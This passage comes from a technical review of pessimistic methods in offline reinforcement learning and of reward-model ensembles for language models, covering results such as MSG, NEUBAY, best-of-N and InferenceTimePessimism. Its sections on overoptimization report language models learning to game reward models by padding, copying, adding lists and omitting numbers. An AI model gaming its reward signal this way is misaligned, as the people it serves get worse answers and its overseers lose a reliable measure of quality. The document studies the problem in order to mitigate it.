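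To fix this, they let each member learn from its own target and subtract the standard deviation only when the policy chooses an action. Since a standard deviation is never negative, subtracting it can never act as a bonus. They tested this method, MSG, on mazes for a simulated four-legged robot. The logged runs follow arbitrary paths, so the policy must piece together a route from parts of different runs. On the two datasets for the largest maze, the reported scores were 15.8 and 14.9 for conservative Q-learning, and 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method in their comparison. MSG with 64 networks scored 72.6 and 71.4. Versions with shared targets, which differ from MSG by two lines of code, failed completely on the mazes.

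These results used a penalty of eight standard deviations. A well-calibrated ensemble should not need such a large penalty, which suggests that the members' disagreement understated their real errors. Training the 64 networks also took about nine times as long as training one. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights take less compute, but they failed in the mazes at most settings. When the log contained only expert behavior, MSG could still need the term from conservative Q-learning. Ghasemipour and colleagues believe that an ensemble can't identify bad actions if its training data contains no examples of them.

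### The case for averaging over plausible worlds

These methods all assume that an action with unknown value deserves a low score. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, treats an ensemble of dynamics models as a set of equally likely worlds and looks for the policy with the highest average return across them. The policy has a memory, so after deployment it can infer which world it is in and adjust.

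The researchers explain the idea with a choice between two slot-machine arms. Arm 0 pays 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. The log contains only pulls of arm 0, so it provides no information about arm 1. The agent then makes 100 pulls. In the researchers' ensemble, uncertainty was about ten times as high for arm 1 as for arm 0. With a large enough penalty on uncertainty, the agent pulled arm 0 every time, for an expected total of 50.

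An agent could instead start by believing that every payoff probability for arm 1 is equally likely, try arm 1 ten times, and then stay with whichever arm looks better. It ends up with 45 if arm 1 never pays, 5 less than the cautious agent, and about 90 if arm 1 pays 90 percent of the time. Averaged over all the possibilities, its total is about 60, close to the 62.5 it could expect if it knew from the start which arm was better. Ni and colleagues trained an agent on this problem without a penalty and found the same pattern. Its returns were slightly lower than the cautious agent's when arm 1 was worse and much higher when arm 1 was better.

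Two features of the example favor averaging. First, the agent gets 100 pulls, so it can use what it learns from a trial many times. With only one pull, both arms would have the same expected payoff and the agent would gain nothing by exploring. Second, the worst arm 1 can do is pay nothing. Suppose instead that it might be a trap that costs 1,000 on the first pull. Since exploring gains only about 10 on average, an averaging agent should avoid arm 1 if it gives the trap a probability above roughly 1 percent. But it can give the trap a probability only if some of the models in its ensemble predict it. The ensemble's predictions about an arm with no data depend on the random starting weights of the networks, and nothing ensures that they include a disaster. A large penalty on unfamiliar actions keeps the agent away from the trap even if no model predicts it.

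To scale the idea up, NEUBAY uses long imagined rollouts, typically 64 to 512 steps. MOPO and its relatives keep rollouts short because prediction errors accumulate, and rely on the penalty to limit overestimated Q-values. When an algorithm trains on a rollout of n steps, it adds up the predicted rewards and then adds γⁿ times the Q-value of the final state. Overestimates come mostly from that last term, and lengthening the rollout shrinks its weight. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 95 percent after 5 steps and 5 percent after 300. NEUBAY stops a rollout only when its models disagree more than they do anywhere in the log, so it still uses epistemic uncertainty to decide when to stop, but it doesn't subtract a penalty from the reward. When the researchers lowered the threshold so that rollouts stopped earlier, Q-values became far too high and scores on many datasets fell almost to zero.

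Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It achieved the best average score on 7 of them, and on 3 of the 7 the lead was statistically significant. Across each group of datasets, however, the best method with built-in pessimism stayed ahead:

| Group of datasets | Number | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and hopping | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL running and hopping | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
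| Robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to NEUBAY, which is one algorithm being compared with the best of many. Conservative Q-learning, for example, averages 61.6 on the first group.

The results for each type of data matter more than these averages. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies and on 5 of 7 from mediocre policies with fairly varied behavior. It was among the best on only 3 of 15 datasets in which mediocre policies behaved in much the same way every time. On one of these narrow datasets, for the hopper, adding a penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. In the mazes, a penalty made NEUBAY perform worse, even though other pessimistic methods perform best there.

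This division fits the theory. A pessimistic policy can roughly match the best behavior that the log covers, so it helps little when all the logged behavior is poor. When the log is narrow, the models have little basis for predicting the results of other behavior, so averaging their predictions helps little. Records of a deployed system or of professionals who follow a protocol are likely to be narrow, which favors a penalty in many of the settings where mistakes are serious. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring the penalty in safety-critical domains.

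### Real robots and the measurement of harm

Most of this evidence comes from simulators, but *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's approach to physical robots. The method trains an ensemble of dynamics models on logged data, subtracts λ times their epistemic uncertainty from each imagined reward, and trains the policy with PPO, a common algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. This is meant to let the policy go somewhat beyond the logged behavior but avoid regions where the models are unreliable.

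The benchmark results for MOPO, MSG and NEUBAY are all average returns. They don't count harmful actions, so a fall or collision matters only to the extent that it reduces the reward. An average can hide the difference between a policy that is always adequate and one that is usually excellent but occasionally disastrous. On one dataset for a walking robot, NEUBAY had the best average score, 106.4, but the standard deviation across training runs was 23. The next best method averaged 95.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Someone deploying the policy from a single training run might well prefer the second method.

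Benchmarks also differ from dangerous applications in how researchers can tune the algorithms. Ni and colleagues followed common practice in the field and chose some of NEUBAY's settings separately for each dataset, by running the trained policies in the test environment and keeping the settings that performed best. This takes only computing time in a simulator, but a hospital that tuned a dosing policy this way would have to try the bad settings on patients.

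## Disagreement among models as a measure of uncertainty

MOReL and MSG both measure uncertainty by how much the members of an ensemble disagree. Developers of language models do the same with ensembles of reward models trained on the same comparisons.

### Why models trained alike disagree on unfamiliar inputs

Suppose that in every training comparison, the better answer is longer and contains more facts. One reward model may learn to score answers by length and another by the number of facts. Both fit the data perfectly, and they will agree about any new answer in which the two features go together. They will disagree about a 2,000-word answer that repeats a single fact. The data don't determine which feature a model learns, so that depends on incidental details of training, such as the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification.

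Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured disagreement within sets of 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models' accuracy on new comparisons like those in their training data hardly varied, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement because it moved the language model toward responses unlike those in the reward models' training data.

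Reward models can disagree even on ordinary answers. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The ten gave widely different scores to one plain, correct answer about who created Superman.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose five reward models score two answers, P and Q. The designer can rank the answers by the mean score, by the lowest score, or by the mean minus λ times the variance:

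| | Answer P | Answer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1, 1.8 | 5.0, 1.5, 2.0, 1.0, 3.0 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Minimum | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Variance | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.99 | 1.5 |

The mean selects Q, mostly because one model gives it a 5. The minimum selects P, and so does the variance penalty with λ = 0.5. If λ is below about 0.25, the variance penalty also selects Q. The minimum has no such setting, but it becomes stricter as the ensemble grows, since each new member can lower it but never raise it.

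Taking the minimum can also go wrong because the ensemble members may score from different baselines. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only how much better one response is than another to the same prompt, so it could add 3 to its score for every response to a prompt and fit the data equally well. If the members add different constants, the lowest score may come from the member with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with an extra training term that pushes the two scores in each comparison to add up to zero.

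### An early success

Ensembles at first seemed to almost eliminate overoptimization. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five smaller reward models. The five learned from the same data and differed only in the random seed, which set the final layer's starting weights and the order of the examples. Because human labelers often disagree, the researchers also ran a version with 25 percent of the comparisons mislabeled. They then selected the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt.

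Ensembles raised the final gold score over the average for a single reward model by up to about 30 percent with correct labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones. The gold score did not decline when the ensemble used its members' lowest score or a variance penalty. It did decline with noisy labels when the ensemble used the mean, because a large overestimate by one member can still raise the average.

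Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization, but did not stop it until the researchers added a penalty on KL divergence from the initial model. A weight of 0.01 on that penalty was enough, with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 20 times larger, at 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. Ensembles of four models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth model helped little.

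The noise in this experiment was convenient because the wrong labels were scattered through the data and didn't favor any particular kind of answer. But human raters may consistently prefer long or confident answers, and every model that learns from their labels can pick up the same preference.

### Different pretraining and the faults that remain

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. For a third task, writing summaries that stay true to their source, they used models trained to detect whether one text supports another. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each one five times for every task, which produced 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles of five reward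 models built from the same pretrained model with ensembles of five built from different ones.

Pretraining gives a network most of the internal features it uses to represent text, and fine-tuning on a modest number of comparisons mostly reuses them. Reward models built on the same pretrained network therefore tend to make errors on the same responses. When a response was chosen because one reward model scored it highest, others from the same pretraining run also scored it too high, while models from other runs scored it significantly lower. This gap persisted in larger models.

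Pretraining the reward models separately helped slightly. The researchers used the largest reward models they tested to select among candidate summaries of Reddit posts, and a still larger reward model judged the selected summaries against those of the original language model. The selected summaries won 90 percent of the time with five separately pretrained reward models, 87.3 percent with five that shared their pretraining, and 85.3 percent with a single one. Under reinforcement learning, the judge's score sometimes fell while the training score rose, most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles.

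A second judge, PaLM 2, detected more overoptimization than the larger reward model did. PaLM 2 is a general language model that was not trained on the preference data. The larger reward model was trained on the same data as the ensembles, so it probably shared some of their errors and overstated their success.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that the rule for combining scores mattered less than it had for Coste and colleagues. Taking the mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results, and taking the minimum did worse overall. Subtracting the standard deviation did slightly better than the mean only with the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. The number of candidates may explain part of the difference, since Eisenstein and colleagues chose among at most 64 responses instead of 12,500. With fewer candidates, there are fewer that could win because one reward model badly overrated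 them, so a penalty has less effect.

The researchers also looked for habits that the whole ensemble rewarded, and found five:

- After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's replies contained lists. In the preference data the figure was about 8 percent, for preferred and rejected replies alike.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
- They also copied more from the post. The longest sequence of characters that the two had in common doubled.
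- Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter.
- It also made them omit numbers. A summary that says less gives the checker less to object to.

Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did not prevent any of these habits. The members disagreed about many unfamiliar responses, but reinforcement learning moved the language model toward responses that all the members got wrong in the same direction.

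### Why a shared error draws no penalty

Suppose someone pads answer P with repetition until it is twice as long. The padding makes the answer worse, but all five reward models score it one point higher. The scores are now 3.0, 3.2, 2.9, 3.1 and 2.8. The mean rises to 3.0 and the minimum to 2.8, while the variance is still 0.02. With λ = 0.5, the penalized score is 2.99. The padded answer beats both P and Q under all three rules. No value of λ changes that, because the models all make the same error and it adds nothing to the disagreement being penalized.

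In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study the limits of averaging by treating the n members of an ensemble as independent results of one training procedure. As n grows, the ensemble's mean score for a response approaches r̄, the average score the response would receive over infinitely many runs of that procedure. The typical distance between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They prove that the true value of a language model optimized against the ensemble's mean approaches, at the same rate, the true value of one optimized against r̄.

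If the errors of the individual runs average out to zero, r̄ is the true reward, and a large enough ensemble leads to the best achievable result. But if every run tends to overrate lists, r̄ does too, and adding members brings the language model closer to one that writes too many lists. This shared error is the "herding" in the title of Eisenstein and colleagues' paper.

The proof first bounds how much the result can change when one reward function replaces another. The difference in true value is at most

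C · SD(true reward) · distance between the two reward functions,

where the distance is a root mean square over responses from the base distribution. Replacing r̄ with the mean of n members makes this distance about 1/√n. The constant C depends on β, the weight on staying close to the base distribution. In the worst case, it is exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest score that either function can give. For scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, that is nearly 5 billion. The theorem therefore identifies what the ensemble converges to, but it does not give a useful number of members.

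Optimization can amplify a scoring error exponentially. The ideal solution to the training problem multiplies the base probability of each response by exp(r/β), up to a common factor, where r is the response's score. If β is 0.5, overrating a response by one point makes it about 7 times as likely as it should be relative to a correctly scored one. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Averaging scores across an ensemble does not reduce this amplification if all the members make the same error.

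### When low disagreement is a bad sign

Errors in real ensembles are usually partly shared. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze J reward models whose errors all have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with one another. The error of their mean score has variance

σ²·(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

while their expected disagreement, measured as variance, is

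σ²·(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

For five models with σ² = 1, the two quantities move in opposite directions:

| Correlation of errors | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, disagreement falls by 90% and the mean becomes more than four times as unreliable. Someone comparing these ensembles might easily mistake the one with a correlation of 0.9 for the best, because its members agree so closely.

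Adding models to an ensemble has limited value when their errors are correlated. Five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more would never bring the total above 2. In a test with existing reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that an ensemble of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models.

No formula that uses only the models' scores can detect an error that all the models share. Suppose every model gives a list-filled answer a score of 3. The answer may really be worth 3, or it may be worth 2 and every model may overrate it by 1. The scores are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this limit in general. To distinguish the cases, a designer needs outside evidence, such as an exact check of a math answer, or an additional assumption about the errors. But if a researcher uses a noisy judge as the standard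 of quality, the judge's noise looks exactly like an error that all the reward models share.

Using models from different developers does not guarantee independent errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a language model on grade-school math problems and rewarded it with the average judgment of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The trained model's accuracy improved at first, then declined with longer training while the average judgment kept rising. The reward used only the average, so the experiment did not test a penalty on disagreement.

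Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested both taking the minimum score and penalizing variance with ensembles of four reward models, and both methods still led to overoptimization. To find out why, they collected responses that the language model produced during training and separated those that resembled the reward model's training data from those with at least one token (a word or piece of a word) that the data made practically impossible at that point. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9 percent of comparisons involving the familiar responses but only 58.1 percent of those involving the unfamiliar ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The share of unfamiliar responses grew as training went on. A penalty works only if the ensemble's members disagree strongly on such responses, and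 Dai and colleagues attribute the failure to members overestimating the same ones.

### Selection for understated uncertainty

A penalty on disagreement lets a second kind of error affect selection. Under the rule V − λu, a candidate can win because its estimated value V is too high or because its estimated uncertainty u is too low, so the optimizer's curse applies to both estimates.

Suppose 100 unfamiliar actions are all worthless and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 3. The ensemble reports this uncertainty correctly for ninety of them but reports 1 for the other ten. Without a penalty, one of those ten is selected 10 percent of the time. With λ = 2, this rises to about 70 percent, and with λ = 3 to more than 90 percent, because a stronger penalty makes the choice depend more on errors in u, the reported uncertainty. If the list also contained a familiar action whose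 value was known precisely to be −1, these ten would be the main reason an unexamined action was selected instead. If any of the ten were harmful, the penalty would do little to prevent its selection.

In a small ensemble, such errors can arise by chance alone. If the members' scores for a response are independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard deviation of five scores will be less than half the true one about 9 percent of the time. With three members, this happens 22 percent of the time. Among 12,500 candidates, an ensemble of five would understate the uncertainty of more than a thousand by at least half. Adding members makes these chance errors rarer but does not correct an understatement that comes from shared training.

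Measurements of disagreement during training can't settle whether the language model is staying among responses that the ensemble members score accurately or moving toward responses that they misjudge in the same way. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues with noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold when reinforcement learning optimized the mean, and only about 20 percent when it also penalized variance. The gold score was higher under the penalty, which suggests that the model mostly stayed among responses the members scored accurately, but someone without a gold model would see only the low variance.

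Banerjee and colleagues use the variance differently, but their method has the same weakness. Ordinary reinforcement learning applies an equally strict penalty to every response for moving away from the initial model. Banerjee and colleagues multiply this penalty by the variance of the response's reward, so the language model can move freely toward responses with well-understood rewards but only slightly toward those with uncertain rewards. They illustrate the idea with three options whose estimated rewards have unequal errors. Over 1,000 simulated sets of estimates, ordinary optimization did worse than choosing at random in 39 percent of cases, while a variance-aware version did so in 0.15 percent. They also prove, for a simplified form of the problem, that accounting for variance never increases the chance of doing worse than the starting policy.

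That guarantee addresses harm more directly than a higher average score does, because it limits the risk of making the system worse than before. But the proof assumes that errors average zero, are independent across responses and have known variances. If an ensemble's variance estimate for a response is a quarter of the true variance, the method applies only a quarter of the intended restraint to that response.

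### How well disagreement predicts error

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether the members of an ensemble disagree most where they are most wrong. They treated a reward model trained on a large set of human comparisons as the truth and trained ensembles on part of its judgments, so they could measure the error of every prediction. The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, which corresponds to about 13 percent of the variation in error. Asking people to label the comparisons on which the members disagreed most worked no better than asking them to label random ones. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because all started from one pretrained model, and later results from Eisenstein and colleagues support this explanation.

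The test covered only summaries, and other models can do better. For example, *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 for an ensemble of dynamics models predicting one step ahead in familiar situations, though the correlation weakened over longer predictions.

Pretraining several large language models just to get more varied reward models would be extremely expensive, so much of the recent work is on ensembles that need less compute. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues attach three small output layers to one shared network and take the lowest of the three scores. In their experiment, this resisted overoptimization about as well as three complete reward models, with much less memory and training time. However, complete models fine-tuned from one pretrained network are not very diverse either, so matching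 them is a weak test. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' robot maze experiments, ensembles whose members shared most of their weights usually failed.

Another option is to give each ensemble member its own low-rank adapter, a small set of additional trained weights that modifies the shared network. An overview in *UMM-RM* (2025) cites evidence that adapters protect against reward hacking better than separate output layers. It also describes averaging the weights of several reward models into one. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single model, but it produces only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalize.

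*RewardUQ* (2026) compares how well several of these designs estimate uncertainty. Each design gives every response a score and a margin, which together form an interval, and a prediction about which of two responses is better counts as confident when their intervals do not overlap. The benchmark rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. The network's size and starting point affected the results more than the method of estimating uncertainty. *RewardUQ* recommends starting from a model that developers have already tuned to predict preferences, which most earlier work did not do.

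This advice may conflict with the need for diversity. A better starting point makes every member more accurate, but members that all start from the same tuned model also inherit its mistakes. The benchmark uses existing comparisons, not responses that reinforcement learning has pushed far from the training data, so it cannot measure how much those shared mistakes would matter under strong selection.

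Afrin and Shihab compared the rules by using each to select solutions to 120 math problems, based on scores from five existing reward models. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the answers could be checked by a program. At least one solution was correct for 44 of the problems. The plain mean selected a correct solution for 12 problems, and the minimum and the uncertainty penalty for 13 each. The single reward model that had done best on separate data selected a correct solution for 9. The test is too small to rule out a benefit from penalizing disagreement, but it provides no evidence that doing so improves on averaging.

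## Pessimistic selection among language model responses

An ensemble requires several reward models, and many developers train only one. Two recent methods make best-of-N selection pessimistic with a single reward model. InferenceTimePessimism limits how far the selected responses can move from the base distribution. A method called caution subtracts a separate penalty from each response's score.

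### Why accuracy rises and then falls

Suppose a language model solves a math problem 10 percent of the time. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The reward model scores every correct answer 1 and nearly every wrong answer 0. But one response in 1,000 is a wrong answer whose style the reward model overrates, and it scores 1.2. Best-of-N returns an overrated answer whenever the candidates include one. Otherwise it returns a correct answer if there is one.

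| Candidates (N) | Returns a correct answer | Returns an overrated answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 50 | 95% | 5% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 99% |

At first, drawing more candidates mostly raises the chance of finding a correct answer. By N = 50, nearly every batch contains a correct answer, so further candidates mostly raise the chance of including an overrated answer. A test on ordinary responses would barely reveal the reward model's flaw, because it scores 999 out of 1,000 correctly.

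### The limit set by coverage

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines how well any method can select responses with an imperfect reward model. It measures the reward model's quality on a given prompt by ε², the model's squared error averaged over responses from the base distribution. In the example, ε² is 0.001 × 1.2² = 0.00144, so the typical error ε is about 0.04.

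They also need a measure of how often the base distribution produces good responses. Let π(y) be the probability of response y under the base distribution, and π*(y) its probability under some better distribution that the method should match. The coverage coefficient is

C = the average of π*(y)/π(y) over responses drawn from π*.

If π* gives only correct answers, and these make up 10 percent of the base distribution, each becomes ten times as likely and C is 10. If only one response in 1,000 were correct, C would be 1,000.

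A standard inequality limits the reward model's average error on responses from any distribution to at most √C·ε, where C is the distribution's coverage coefficient. Subtracting this margin from the average score gives a lower confidence bound for a whole distribution instead of a single action. In the example, a distribution of correct answers has an average score of 1 and a margin of 0.12, so its lower bound is 0.88. A distribution of overrated answers has an average score of 1.2, but its C is 1,000 and its margin is 1.2, so its lower bound is 0, which is also its true value.

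Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can avoid a loss of about this size. For any method and any C of at least 16, up to the largest value the base distribution allows, there is a problem on which the method falls short of π* by at least

¼·√(C·ε²).

With C = 100 and a typical error of 0.05, the shortfall is at least 0.125. Drawing more candidates does not help, because a developer can't tell from the reward model's scores which scores are wrong. Only a more accurate reward model, or a base distribution that gives good responses more often, can lower this minimum.

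### Why best-of-N fails at large N

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall by a sum of two terms. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, it is

C/N + √N·ε.

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough response, which shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss from selecting overrated responses, which grows with N.

The second term reflects a real weakness of best-of-N. For any N, all of the reward model's error can fall on a set of bad responses with a total probability of 1/N. Because these responses are rare, the reward model can overrate each by √N·ε without exceeding the allowed average error. A batch of N candidates includes at least one of them about 63 percent of the time, and best-of-N then selects it if its inflated score is the highest. Huang and colleagues construct a problem of this kind in their proof, placing the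 errors on responses that the base distribution rarely produces.

A small N avoids these responses but may miss the good ones. The researchers combine the two cases to show that for every N there is a problem with small C on which best-of-N loses about ε^(2/3), whereas the general limit is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, that is a loss of about 0.01 instead of 0.001. Best-of-N can come close to the limit when no response is much more likely under π* than under the base distribution, but even then the developer has to choose N well. The right N may differ from prompt to prompt, and a developer who sees only proxy scores may have no way to find it.

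### Choosing by rejection sampling

InferenceTimePessimism, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, separates the number of candidates from the strength of selection. A second setting, β, determines how strongly the method favors high scores. It works as follows:

1. Draw N candidates from the base distribution and score each one. Call the score V.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(0, V − t)/β over the candidates is exactly 1.
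3. Give each candidate the weight w = max(0, V − t)/β. Candidates that score below the threshold get a weight of zero.
4. Go through a set of N candidates one at a time and accept each with probability w/M, where M is the weight that the highest possible score would get. Return the first one accepted.
5. If no candidate is accepted, return one more draw from the base distribution.

The theory uses fresh candidates in step 4, but in the experiments the researchers reused the first batch and fell back on ordinary best-of-N when they accepted no candidate.

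Accepting or rejecting random draws in this way is called rejection sampling. With enough candidates, the result is close to a draw from the distribution that maximizes

average score − β·(C − 1)/2,

where C is that distribution's own coverage coefficient. The quantity (C − 1)/2 is the chi-squared divergence from the base distribution. Penalizing it is a form of pessimism because a larger C allows a larger average error in the scores.

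In the math example, with β = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.51. Correct answers get a weight of 9.9, overrated answers 13.9 and other wrong answers zero. The method returns a correct answer 98.6 percent of the time and an overrated one 1.4 percent. It needs about 14 candidates on average. With a million candidates available, these percentages would stay the same, but best-of-N would almost certainly return an overrated answer.

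The percentages depend on β. With β = 0.2, the method stays so close to the base distribution that 44 percent of its answers are ordinary wrong answers. With β = 0.001, 21 percent of its answers are overrated.

The weight rises linearly with the score, whereas it would rise exponentially under the more common KL penalty. Huang and colleagues note that a KL penalty can fail to reach the limit no matter how it is set, and that simulating it by rejection sampling can take exponentially many candidates.

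### What "does not degrade with N" guarantees

For InferenceTimePessimism, the shortfall from π* is at most a constant times

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β,

as long as N is large enough, roughly 1/β when rewards lie between 0 and 1. N does not appear in the expression. If β is about ε/√C, all three terms are of the same size and the method matches the general limit up to a constant. Someone choosing β this way would have to know both ε and C, and usually knows neither.

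Huang and colleagues call the method "scaling-monotonic", but the theorem only guarantees a floor for average true reward that holds however large N becomes. Accuracy need not rise with every added candidate, and if the method starts above the floor, accuracy can fall toward it as N grows. The floor depends on the quality of the reward model and the base distribution, and may be too low to be useful when ε is large or good responses are very rare.

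An average can also hide rare harm. In the example with β = 0.05, the method returns overrated answers 1.4 percent of the time, while the base model produces them 0.1 percent of the time. If those answers were dangerous and not just wrong, the method would be far safer than best-of-N with thousands of candidates, but it would still give a dangerous answer 14 times as often as the base model does without selection.

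### Results on math and science questions

Huang and colleagues tested the method on grade-school math problems (a dataset called GSM8K), harder competition-style problems (MATH) and college questions in math and chemistry (from MMLU). They generated about 20,000 responses to each question with several small language models and scored them with four reward models. They then compared best-of-N at N = 8,192 with InferenceTimePessimism at its best β. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the percentage changes in accuracy relative to the base model were:

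| Reward model's size (parameters) | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −12% | +4% |
| 2 billion | +22% | +25% |
| 3 billion | +58% | +57% |
| 8 billion | +64% | +53% |

The pattern was similar for other models and tasks. With the smallest reward model, InferenceTimePessimism beat best-of-N in 10 of 11 comparisons and tied in the other. With the largest, it beat best-of-N in only 4 of 11. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favors the pessimistic method because the researchers tuned β but left N at 8,192. They report that best-of-N does about equally well when they tune N too.

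They attribute this to the tasks. When every answer is either right or wrong, theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N will be nearly optimal. In one GSM8K problem they examined closely, the largest reward model gave its highest scores only to correct answers. On such a problem, a very large N leads to a correct answer every time, so more cautious selection can only lower accuracy.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts how pessimistic the selection is for each prompt, using the candidates' scores to estimate how heavy the tail of the score distribution is. If the tail is light, meaning that very high scores are extremely rare, its theory favors picking the highest-scoring response, since a high score is then likely to indicate an excellent response. If the tail is heavy, meaning that extreme scores are fairly common, its theory favors pessimism, because the reward model may be badly wrong at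 the extremes. The method outperformed fixed selection rules in tests on math, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences. However, it can't determine from the scores alone whether a particular extreme score is a mistake.

### Caution: penalizing unfamiliar responses

InferenceTimePessimism treats two responses with the same score the same way, even if one is an ordinary solution and the other is bizarre. *From Curiosity to Caution* distinguishes between them by adapting curiosity, a reinforcement learning idea that gives an agent a bonus for reaching situations where a prediction network makes large errors. Such errors suggest that the situation is new, and the paper's method, caution, penalizes them instead of rewarding them.

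A reward model converts a response into a long list of internal numbers, or features, before it computes a score. The researchers train a second, simpler network to predict these features from the response. It trains on the language model's own responses to practice problems, which don't need to be labeled right or wrong. Its predictions become accurate on typical responses but tend to be further off on unusual ones. The penalty u is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features, and the system selects the response with the highest V − λ·u. This takes about as much computation as scoring each response a second time.

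The researchers tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and up to 512 candidates per question. They trained the prediction network only on GSM8K. MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks mostly outside math, tested whether the penalty works on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

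| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three tests. On GSM8K, it also raised the peak by about three percentage points, so a developer using the reward model alone could not have matched it by choosing a better N.

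The researchers also tried an older method, random network distillation, in which the prediction network learns to imitate a network with random weights. With these random features, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for the reward model's own features. Prediction networks that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the prediction error of simpler ones but selected slightly worse answers. The researchers explain that a network that is too good at predicting features also predicts those of unusual responses, so its errors no longer distinguish unusual responses from ordinary ones.

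### When the penalty works better alone

On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the penalty did better without the reward model. This is awkward for a method meant to correct a reward model, because the penalty alone selects the response with the most predictable features and doesn't measure quality.

The result suggests that the reward model was worse than uninformative on BigBench-Hard. If its scores had been unrelated to correctness, accuracy would have been the same at every N. Instead, accuracy fell to 1.7 percent, so the highest scores must have gone mostly to responses that counted as wrong. Subtracting a penalty from such scores reduces the loss of accuracy, but ignoring them and choosing at random avoids it.

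Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, offer a way to discover this before deployment. They combine several models' scores in a weighted sum, in which weights can be negative, and set the weights using 200 questions with known answers. In one test on multiple-choice science questions, they used an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could control. When it was right less than about 40 percent of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, its best weight was negative, because its preference for an answer was evidence against that answer. On GSM8K, they combined four language models' scores to select among responses from the weakest of the four. This raised accuracy from 43.7 percent for a single response to 62.8 percent, compared with 59.4 percent for the best version of best-of-N. When the strongest model wrote the responses, the combination gave no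 advantage. The method requires questions that have checked answers and resemble those the system will face, which are hard to collect for rare and harmful behavior.

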